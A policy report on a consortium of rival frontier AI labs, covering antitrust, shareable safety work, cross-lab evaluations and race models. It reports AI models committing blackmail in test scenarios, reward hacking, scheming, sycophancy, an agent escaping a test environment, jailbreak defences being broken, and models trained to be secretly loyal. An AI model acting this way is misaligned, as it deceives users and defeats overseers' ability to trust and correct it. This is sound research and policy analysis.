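
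Antitrust officials were sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning established labs could use it to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a specific concern. He mentioned the 2014 statement on cybersecurity. Bloomberg reported in September that the department was considering new guidance for AI.

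Their Democratic predecessors mostly agreed. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws already applied to dangerous AI products. Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's job, argued that labs needed no exemption to work together on safety because antitrust law had never prohibited it. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

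But most of these objections concern cooperation on safety in general, which Amodei's critics and supporters agree is often legal. They are weaker against his narrower point that labs might need permission to agree on a slower pace. Officials who believe such an agreement would be a cartel have a consistent reason to refuse permission, but they then have to rely on each lab's restraint or on regulation. The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments.

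The antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November were also reluctant to create an exemption, but for different reasons. One thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep the public safe, and wanted binding rules before release. Another recalled that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. A third feared that Congress would write a rule that new technology soon made obsolete. At least one would accept an exemption, because letting labs coordinate openly without one might gradually weaken antitrust law.

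One expert objected even to letting regulators weigh safety against competition. Antitrust agencies can estimate how an agreement would affect prices, the expert argued, but they have no special ability to judge whether a six-month delay would prevent a disaster. If they accepted safety as a reason to limit competition, other industries would ask them to accept jobs or national security too. The expert still wanted the agencies to issue guidance, because they can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

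Guidance would help most with joint testing and exchanges of technical information, where officials already seem willing to approve what the labs want to do. It would help much less with a pacing agreement, because subscribers could still sue.

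## Which frontier AI work rival labs could pool

Frontier AI labs could defend joint safety research in court more easily than a joint slowdown, but much of what a lab calls safety research also helps it build a better product. Labs might find it easy to share some work that has little to do with safety, such as checking the chips they buy for faults.

The history of chip consortia suggests four questions about each kind of work. Do all the labs need it, as every Sematech member needed machines that could run all day? Would sharing it reveal what sets a lab apart, as sharing a process recipe would for a chipmaker? Can members check what each one contributes, or could a lab join and hold back? Would spreading the results make the world more dangerous? Chipmakers seldom had to ask this last question about their research, but criminals as well as labs could use a reliable way around an AI model's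 safeguards.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) addresses a similar question about rival countries. It rates research areas by whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm. Countries have more reason to fear sabotage than companies do, so the ratings are probably somewhat cautious for labs.

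The answers in this table are judgments, and a lab with a lead in some area would be more reluctant to share it.

| Work | Do all labs need it? | Does sharing reveal a lab's advantage? | Can members check contributions? | Does wider knowledge raise danger? | What labs could pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Yes | Little, for released models | Yes, by rerunning the tests | Sometimes | Most tests |
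| Incident and threat reports | Yes | Little | No, a lab can stay silent | Until labs fix the weakness | Nearly all |
| Interpretability | Yes | The tools reveal little, findings about new models more | Yes, on models anyone can download | Somewhat | Tools |
| Alignment methods | Yes | Often | Partly | Somewhat | Tests, and some methods |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Little | Partly | Yes, if attackers learn the details | Standards and warnings |
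| Chips and data centres | Mostly, though some design their own chips | Only for a lab's own designs | Yes, by measuring | Yes, if training gets cheaper for everyone | Fault and security tests |
| Training data | Yes | Yes | Partly | Somewhat | Lists of dangerous material to leave out |
| Training methods | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Almost nothing |

### Work that labs could share in part

Labs badly need better safety evaluations. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within an hour of each other in February 2026, and both said they could not rule out certain dangerous abilities. All of Anthropic's cyberattack tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company surveyed 16 employees to judge whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Labs could split the cost of writing harder tests. But *In Which Areas of Technical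 AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* points out that testers need techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its products. Tests for biological weapons also contain expert knowledge that labs should not circulate widely.

Labs could pool incident reports, since a report that an AI agent escaped from a test environment reveals little about how the lab trained it. But outsiders can't see what a lab leaves out. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lab that expects such a lawsuit has reason to put less in writing, so voluntary reports may omit the cases other labs most need to hear about.

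Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Labs can compare their tools on open-weight models, which anyone can download, without revealing anything about their own models. Findings about a lab's newest model are more sensitive because they can show how to train it better. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is analysing OpenAI's models during training to help with debugging and alignment. It will publish its findings, though ITPro reports that the main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

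A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. All the labs face the same thieves, so they gain from warning one another about attempted thefts. They could also agree on security standards. But a detailed plan of one lab's defences would help an attacker who obtained it, so labs should not share these plans.

Chips and data centres look most like the machines that Sematech tested. Labs that buy the same chips could share records of which ones fail and how attackers might get into them. But work that makes computing cheaper lets everyone train more capable models, including people who ignore safety. Joint research on verification, such as hardware that shows what a data centre's chips are doing, avoids most of this problem and could help labs check whether the others are keeping their promises. The risk with verification research is that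 a partner might build in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance.

Training methods are the AI equivalent of a process recipe. They include the order of the training stages, the mix of data in each, and hundreds of settings that a lab found by expensive trial and error. How a lab selects and cleans its data is nearly as valuable, though labs could agree on dangerous material to remove, such as instructions for making a virus more infectious.

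### What happened when labs tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each used the other's API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to a model, and each relaxed some of its own filters that would have blocked the other's tests.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude invented situations and played the user in long conversations. Another Claude model scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that for some measures Anthropic averaged scores from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

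Anthropic judged o3 to be as well aligned as its own models, or better, on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including recipes for bombs and plans for terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic, agreeing with users too readily and sometimes encouraging people who appeared delusional. In a scenario that tempted models to commit blackmail, o3 did so in 9 percent of trials and o4-mini in 1 percent.

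OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. On questions chosen to provoke made-up answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. In tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its instructions, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best.

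Neither company treated the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using its tools in about 6 percent of conversations. OpenAI reused some prompts that human testers had developed against its own models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic could not run tests that required access to the OpenAI models' private reasoning, but OpenAI could read and quote Claude's.

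The exercise gave each lab tests it would not have written itself. OpenAI said most of Anthropic's tests matched its own priorities, but some covered less familiar behaviour, such as whether a model would report its user to the press. Bowman and colleagues still expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they took so much organising, and thought publishing the tests would reach more developers with less effort. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude soon after the tests, accusing OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's terms by using Claude's data to compete.

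Early in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a binding contract for more tests of each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* (OpenAI and Anthropic in Talks to Stress-Test Each Other) reported that the contract would have covered commercial models but not unreleased ones, and that each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. The contract would therefore have excluded the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

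The contract's fate is unclear. SBS News' *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* (OpenAI and Anthropic Pursue a Pact to Test Each Other's Models) reported that a person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had completed it before the attack. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) repeats a podcast's account that the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. He suggests distillation and liability as possible obstacles. In distillation, a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Liability is a concern because a lab that releases a model after a rival's written warning has created evidence against itself.

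Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also written papers together, including two in 2025. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitor can check it for signs of bad intent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) warned that labs could lose this useful safety check because some kinds of training could make the reasoning misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The papers dealt with a general risk and with published defences, so the researchers could cooperate without revealing how their employers trained models.

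Labs have opened up more to outside evaluators than to rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, an evaluator may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of a model, which OpenAI could hardly show to Anthropic. But that month Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much of the testing still took place within the companies.

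### Why alignment methods are the hardest to share

Alignment methods train a model to do what its developers intend. Customers want that too, so a lab that is better at alignment often has a better product.

Gray Swan, a startup that assesses rival companies' models in the same way, has found large differences between them. In December 2026 it published rates of reward hacking, where a model exploits a gap in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Over 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. It was 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

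A model that cheats is unsafe because its developers cannot trust it when nobody is checking. It is also worse at programming, since it may write code that passes the tests but fails in use. If OpenAI explained to SpaceXAI how it made cheating so rare, there would be one fewer untrustworthy model, but OpenAI would also strengthen a competitor, as a chipmaker would by sharing a better process recipe.

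Two labs might trade methods if each can teach the other something. Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in a document or web page could take control of a model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attacks succeeding 2.3 percent of the time. Google could offer its defence in exchange for another lab's help in reducing reward hacking. But each lab would have to trust that the other had explained its whole method, because it could check only by training a model with that method.

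Labs could more easily share a safeguard that adds to their costs and gives customers little. For example, a second model could read everything an AI agent does and stop it when something looks wrong. This makes the agent slower and more expensive, so no lab has a commercial lead to protect by keeping the method secret, but each has a reason not to use it while its rivals go without. Pooling the research would make the safeguard cheaper, but the labs might also need a common standard before any of them adopted it.

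Many methods fall between these two cases. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the 2025 tests suggested that OpenAI's models should refuse uncertain questions more often and Anthropic's less often. The best balance depends partly on safety and partly on what customers will tolerate. Labs can share a test that counts false answers and unnecessary refusals and still compete to reduce both.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

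Chipmakers can reveal a good deal to a rival before it hurts them much, because using manufacturing knowledge takes time and machines. Rapidus had IBM's process and engineers trained by IBM, and still reportedly struggled to make working memory cells. An AI lab's know-how is mostly software, plus the judgment of the people who write it. A rival that learns a better training method can try it in its next training run, on computers it already has.

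Even if a lab shares only access to its model, rivals can use the model's answers to help train their own, whereas a buyer learns very little about how to make a chip from using one.

AI researchers can take what they know to another company more easily than the Japanese engineers of the 1970s could. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A promise like Sematech's, not to hire staff on loan from member companies without their employer's consent, would prevent the consortium from hiring away an AI lab's researchers but would not prevent other members from doing so.

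Labs already worry about this with outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that labs have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once.

AI research also goes out of date quickly. When the two labs published their 2025 tests on August 27, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1. IMEC works three to ten years ahead of what chipmakers need, but an AI lab cannot plan that far ahead with any confidence. A researcher who spent two years at a consortium, as Sematech's secondees usually did, might return to find nobody using the methods they had worked on.

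Labs lose less by sharing short-lived secrets. A lab could use a new alignment method for six months, then share it once its researchers had moved on to something better. Rivals would run less safe models in the meantime, but they would get the method sooner than if they had to discover it themselves.

### Three designs for pooling AI work

**A shared safety institute.** Labs would pay an independent institute to develop evaluations, interpretability tools and a common system for reporting incidents. Its own staff would work with researchers on loan from the labs. Each lab would keep ownership of its models but give the institute access to them. The institute would own the tests and tools and license them to every member, much as IMEC does with its shared results.

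Members should use most of these results in their own labs, since that is the institute's purpose. They should not see secret test questions, which they could train their models to answer, or what the institute learns about a rival's unreleased model. Permanent staff could handle both, while researchers on loan worked on tools and open-weight models. The institute would also need to decide what it could publish. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over evaluators' reports as late as October 5, 2026, though Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by October 8. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. An institute with several members could insist on the same terms for all of them.

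Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that could grow into such an institute, but its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Move to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation).

**Shared computing for safety and science.** Many proposals for a large public AI laboratory are named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund jointly. People mean different things by a "CERN for AI". *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* distinguishes several meanings, including an international institute that tests models, a way to give Europe more computing power, and a joint project to build frontier models.

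The *CERN for AI EU report*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a European research centre that would spend €35 billion over three years on several approaches to trustworthy AI. Its average annual spending would be about 12 times IMEC's 2023 revenue. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the centre would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, on no more than five sites, to compete with leading companies by 2026. CFG wants Europe to catch up with the American labs, so its plan is closer to founding a new rival than to pooling research between existing ones.

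A joint research centre for rival labs could set aside computing power for safety experiments and for scientific uses of AI, such as in biology. The centre would own any model it trained. Researchers from member labs could run experiments on that model inside the centre but could not copy its weights, though they could still remember how it was trained. If the centre published its methods, as CERN publishes its physics, labs outside it could use them too. The centre would do better to publish safety results and use training methods that were simple or already well known, so that members learned little that would make their products more powerful.

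*A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* argues that a new public laboratory would remain two or three generations behind the companies unless they paused. Researchers could develop many interpretability tools on older models, but they would need the newest models to find out what those might do when they escape control. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage favours a public laboratory but thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries.

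Rival labs could work together on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he had always dreamed that labs would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). For example, labs could lend researchers to a single training project while continuing to sell their own products.

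Governments could give labs a reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, with access to advanced chips as a key incentive. "Airbus for AI", a plan from Public AI (2025), would instead create a multilateral laboratory for countries that do not want to depend on the big technology companies. It would be closer to a joint company like Rapidus than to a consortium, because it would build its own model.

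A project company could own the jointly trained model, and the participating governments could hold a veto over its release. If every member received a copy of the weights, the labs would have the same model and compete mainly on the products they built around it. The company could instead keep the weights and let members use the model through an API. It would then have to watch for distillation, since its customers would also be its competitors.

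Researchers could take a joint project's training methods back to their labs even if the weights stayed in one place. Suppose three labs each lend 50 researchers, who discover a way to cut the cost of training by 30 percent. All 150 can explain the idea to a colleague in a few minutes. When they return, each lab can do a $1 billion training run for $700 million, and the project cannot prove that a lab got the method from its researchers rather than finding it independently. MITI wanted the young engineers at ICOT to bring back what they had learned, but a joint AGI project would have to prevent this if member labs were not supposed to use the results themselves.

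The project could give each researcher only part of the method, as weapons programmes do, but people who cannot discuss their work solve problems more slowly. It could also bar returning researchers from training new models for six months or a year, by which time some of what they knew would be out of date. Labs would be reluctant to lend their best people on those terms. Limiting the computing power each member lab used for its own training would restrict what the lab could do with any knowledge brought back from the project. But the limit would also be a pacing agreement, which carries antitrust risk.

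## Whether a consortium of separate AI labs would slow a race or speed it

AI labs that pooled some of their research would still sell competing models, so each would still want to be ahead. Sharing might make them more careful, because a lab that came second would lose less. It might also bring dangerous models sooner, because each lab could build on what the others had learned. Both could happen at once, and which effect is larger depends mostly on what the labs pool.

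### The case that it would slow the race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to mean that each lab would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same.

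A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18.

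A consortium could make slowing down less risky for its members. If the labs shared the profits from a joint model, each would lose less by coming second. Evaluators who worked with every member could confirm to each lab that the others were running the safety tests they had promised, so no lab would need to skip its own tests for fear of falling behind.

A consortium would have the staff, meetings and common measurements that labs need to agree on a limit to the pace of development and check that everyone keeps to it. When Anthropic has a new model that advances the frontier, for example, it now waits 14 days before using it to help develop later models, except for safety work. A consortium could make this wait a rule for all its members and decide which models the rule covered. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

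### The case that it would speed the race up

New generations of chips arrived faster while companies were planning them together, and members of Japan's consortia often hurried to turn joint research into products. AI labs would have the same reason to hurry, because the company that first puts a shared discovery in a product earns the most from it.

Suppose a powerful new model takes 18 months to build, and three methods would each cut that time by three months. The first lab knows two of the methods, the second knows the other one and the third knows none. Working separately, they need 12, 15 and 18 months. If they share all three methods, each lab can finish in nine. The first model then arrives three months sooner, and the first lab loses the three-month lead it could have used for extra testing.

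Labs might speed up even if they pooled only safety research. Some safety research makes models more useful, such as methods that stop a model from cheating on programming tasks. Labs could also spend the money they saved by sharing tests on larger training runs.

Safety researchers often need the newest models, which gives a safety-minded lab a reason to stay near the front. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", but argues that a leading lab has more power to pull others towards good practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that staying ahead encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence too, and doubts that the safety practices they copy are good enough to make up for it. A consortium that needed frontier models for its research would have the same problem.

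### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to quantify both arguments. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

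A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

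> s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The most safety the leader can afford is therefore Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, suppose Δ = 0.3, e = 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 percent chance of getting 0.5, which is also an expected payoff of 0.3, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.5. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it let the leader win.

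| What the labs share | Δ | e | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70 percent |
| Some of the gains | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40 percent |
| Most of the gains | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | None |
| Capability research only | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| Some of the gains and capability research | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80 percent |

Sharing the gains makes the race safer by lowering e, but sharing capability research makes it more dangerous by lowering Δ, the leader's advantage. A consortium that does both makes the race safer only if it reduces e by a larger proportion than Δ. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies and discoveries to build trust and so reduce e, but they don't mention that this could also reduce Δ.

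Nobody has measured how much AI labs mind losing to a rival (e in the model), and sharing profits would reduce only part of it. Someone who thinks a rival would use powerful AI recklessly will still mind losing, even with a share of the rival's profits. Labs could also promise to share their gains without forming a consortium. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this idea by building on the same model.

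Pooled safety research need not change e or Δ, but it can reduce how much each precaution slows a lab. If each precaution slowed a lab half as much, the leader could double its safety level, from 0.3 to 0.6 when Δ is 0.3 and e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through this case, but they find that the risk falls when cutting corners gives a team less of an advantage.

### What the labs should know about one another

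Members of a consortium learn about each other's progress, and in the 2013 model that makes a disaster more likely. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A leader cuts its precautions when it knows its rival is close behind, and it can't tell when that is the case if it knows neither capability.

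AI labs cannot go back to knowing nothing about each other, because they sell their AI systems and publish test scores. In the race model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't respond if a rival later breaks a promise.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can advance together no faster than safety research does. At intermediate levels of danger, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

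In the simplest case, once capability gets ahead of safety, disasters arrive at a constant rate. The firms can pace themselves only if that rate is at least:

> (1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. Firms will then slow down to wait for safety research at a lower level of danger, because they give up less growth by waiting. This favours a consortium that speeds up safety research.

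Making the firms friendlier looks less helpful under the formula. If g is 0.5 and β falls from 1 to 0.5 because a rival's progress does a firm less harm, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and racing together becomes more profitable for both firms. In the 2013 model, by contrast, only one team wins, so caring less about losing can only help.

The two models also differ on how the size of the lead matters. When the firms pace themselves, a leader that chooses to wait lets the follower catch up, and then the two advance together. A smaller gap shortens the wait, so pooling capability research could make an agreement easier to reach, though it would also bring both firms to the danger sooner.

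Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm can hide a new model for six months, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps pace with safety research can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, pacing can survive only if the delay before detection is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it. An evaluator could tell every member that a lab had exceeded the limit without revealing how the lab trained its model.

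More openness does not always make an early stop to a race more likely. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. It finds that if the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely. Each firm would rather wait to see its rival stop, and with faster detection it loses less by waiting. Once detection is fast enough, an early stop becomes possible again.

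A shared danger may not restrain the labs at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race where the winner gains a large advantage, and finds conditions under which the players race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. If labs expect almost everything to go to whoever builds AGI first, this model probably describes their situation better than one where both firms keep earning profits.

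These results favour a consortium that pools safety research and lets evaluators check each lab's pace, but mostly count against pooling training methods. Even a safety consortium would need an agreed limit, because members that thought the danger was low would use the cheaper precautions and keep racing. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* consider only their own lost profits, but a disaster could do the public far more harm. They would therefore accept more danger than the public should, which is a good reason for a government to set the limit.

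### Who would get to join

Limits written by AI labs could protect those labs as well as the public. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their standards body without government oversight, and its tests could affect their competitors too. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and whom they protect, according to The Straits Times. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

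Newcomers find fixed costs especially hard to bear. The Townhall opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can easily absorb the cost of audits while a startup cannot. If joining a consortium and passing its tests cost $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of that revenue, while a startup with $50 million would spend 40 percent.

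Developers of open-weight models might be unable to comply, however much they spent. A lab that sells access to its model can watch for misuse, add safeguards or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't do these things for their copies. A rule that required any of them would exclude open models, even if that wasn't its purpose. According to Townhall, Meta has the most to lose, because its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

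If only the leading labs paused for four months and Meta kept its pace, Meta could catch up. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies and would not shield them from legal liability, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That narrow scope answers much of the complaint about startups, but a growing company would have to meet the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects that rules aimed only at labs with large legal teams would let those labs write them, Freedom Bunker reports.

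Critics, including competitors and opinion writers, have not shown that the labs want a slowdown mainly to protect their profits. But the labs' motives matter less than the consortium's membership rules. Sematech kept Cypress, a nonmember, from buying a new machine simply because it wanted to give its members something in return for their dues.

Open membership would reduce the problem. The Paris call, for example, is still accepting signatories, according to BetaKit. A consortium could charge dues as a share of revenue, without the minimum that kept small chipmakers out of Sematech. It could also let newcomers pay for access to earlier results, as IMEC does, and publish its safety tools so that outsiders would lose little. It would withhold only secret test questions and details that would help an attacker.

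A consortium could give independent members, such as government officials, open-model developers and business customers, enough votes to block rules that served mainly to exclude competitors. DARPA's representative at Sematech had no vote. Companies that failed the consortium's tests should also be able to appeal to someone outside it.

Government seats in a consortium would not guarantee an open market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years, according to Townhall. Le Pogam complains that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling the officials who could switch it off. A consortium that published the reasons for each decision and gave votes to several kinds of member would be harder for officials or large labs to take over.

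Open membership suits safety research better than a joint training project, which would give each additional lab methods it could use to catch up.

### One merged project instead

Labs that merged their frontier work would no longer have to race one another, whereas a consortium would leave the number of competing teams unchanged. By the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with five teams and 42 percent with two, assuming that enmity between teams is e = 1, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and every team knows the others' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number.

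Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, argues that merging labs would probably not reduce racing much. Teams within a single project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate projects. Competition also benefits safety, because rival labs look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible. A single project would lose much of this benefit, but a consortium could preserve it, since its members would still have reasons to point out each other's mistakes.

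Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing, and it would have less reason to sell its best models. It would probably also work more closely with the US government. A small group inside the project could more easily train the models to be secretly loyal to that group, which would increase the risk of a coup.

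A government could require the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. It could also bar the project from some activities, such as political lobbying. But a powerful project might ignore these rules, whereas a lab with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

Merging the labs into a single project would leave fewer security systems for thieves to attack, and the project could spend more on each. But the project would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might try harder to steal its models. Forethought calls the overall effect of a single project very unclear, but its best guess is that a single project is a bad idea because it would concentrate power.

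A consortium is a better choice than a merger if most of the danger comes from labs neglecting precautions that they could take together. It is a weaker choice if each lab will race regardless of what the others promise, because a lab can leave a consortium more easily than a merged firm. A consortium could also concentrate power if all its members depended on one joint model, especially if a single company controlled the weights.

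### What China would do

A slowdown in the United States could shrink its lead over China. Amodei writes that American labs' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American agreement delayed the next generation of models by three months and Chinese labs carried on, the delay would use up a quarter to half of a lead of that size.

Forethought points out that if a merged project pooled the labs' computing power and got further ahead, it could pause for longer at a dangerous moment. A consortium that shared computing power could do the same to a lesser extent. But China might pool its own labs' work in response. And if the American government had justified the effort as a way to beat China, it might find it politically difficult to stop.

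Governments have often copied foreign research consortia, as they did after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project. A US-backed consortium to build more powerful AI would probably provoke a Chinese one, even if American officials described theirs as defensive.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a country as racing if its main aim in AI is to speed up its own work and reach AGI first. Such a country avoids rules that would slow it down and tries to slow its competitors. Under this definition, a consortium that pooled training methods to beat China would be part of the race, even if it also did safety research. The paper argues that racing faces serious problems even if one accepts many of its supporters' assumptions.

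Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with it. He says any deal with an authoritarian government must account for the possibility of secret cheating, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks China is "very unlikely to join a global agreement", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

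Fudenberg and Koh think the results of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Hidden progress would then be a major obstacle, since neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its labs. An American consortium could study ways to check whether labs are keeping to a limit without that access, such as verification hardware. It could share that research with Chinese labs without teaching them how to train better models.
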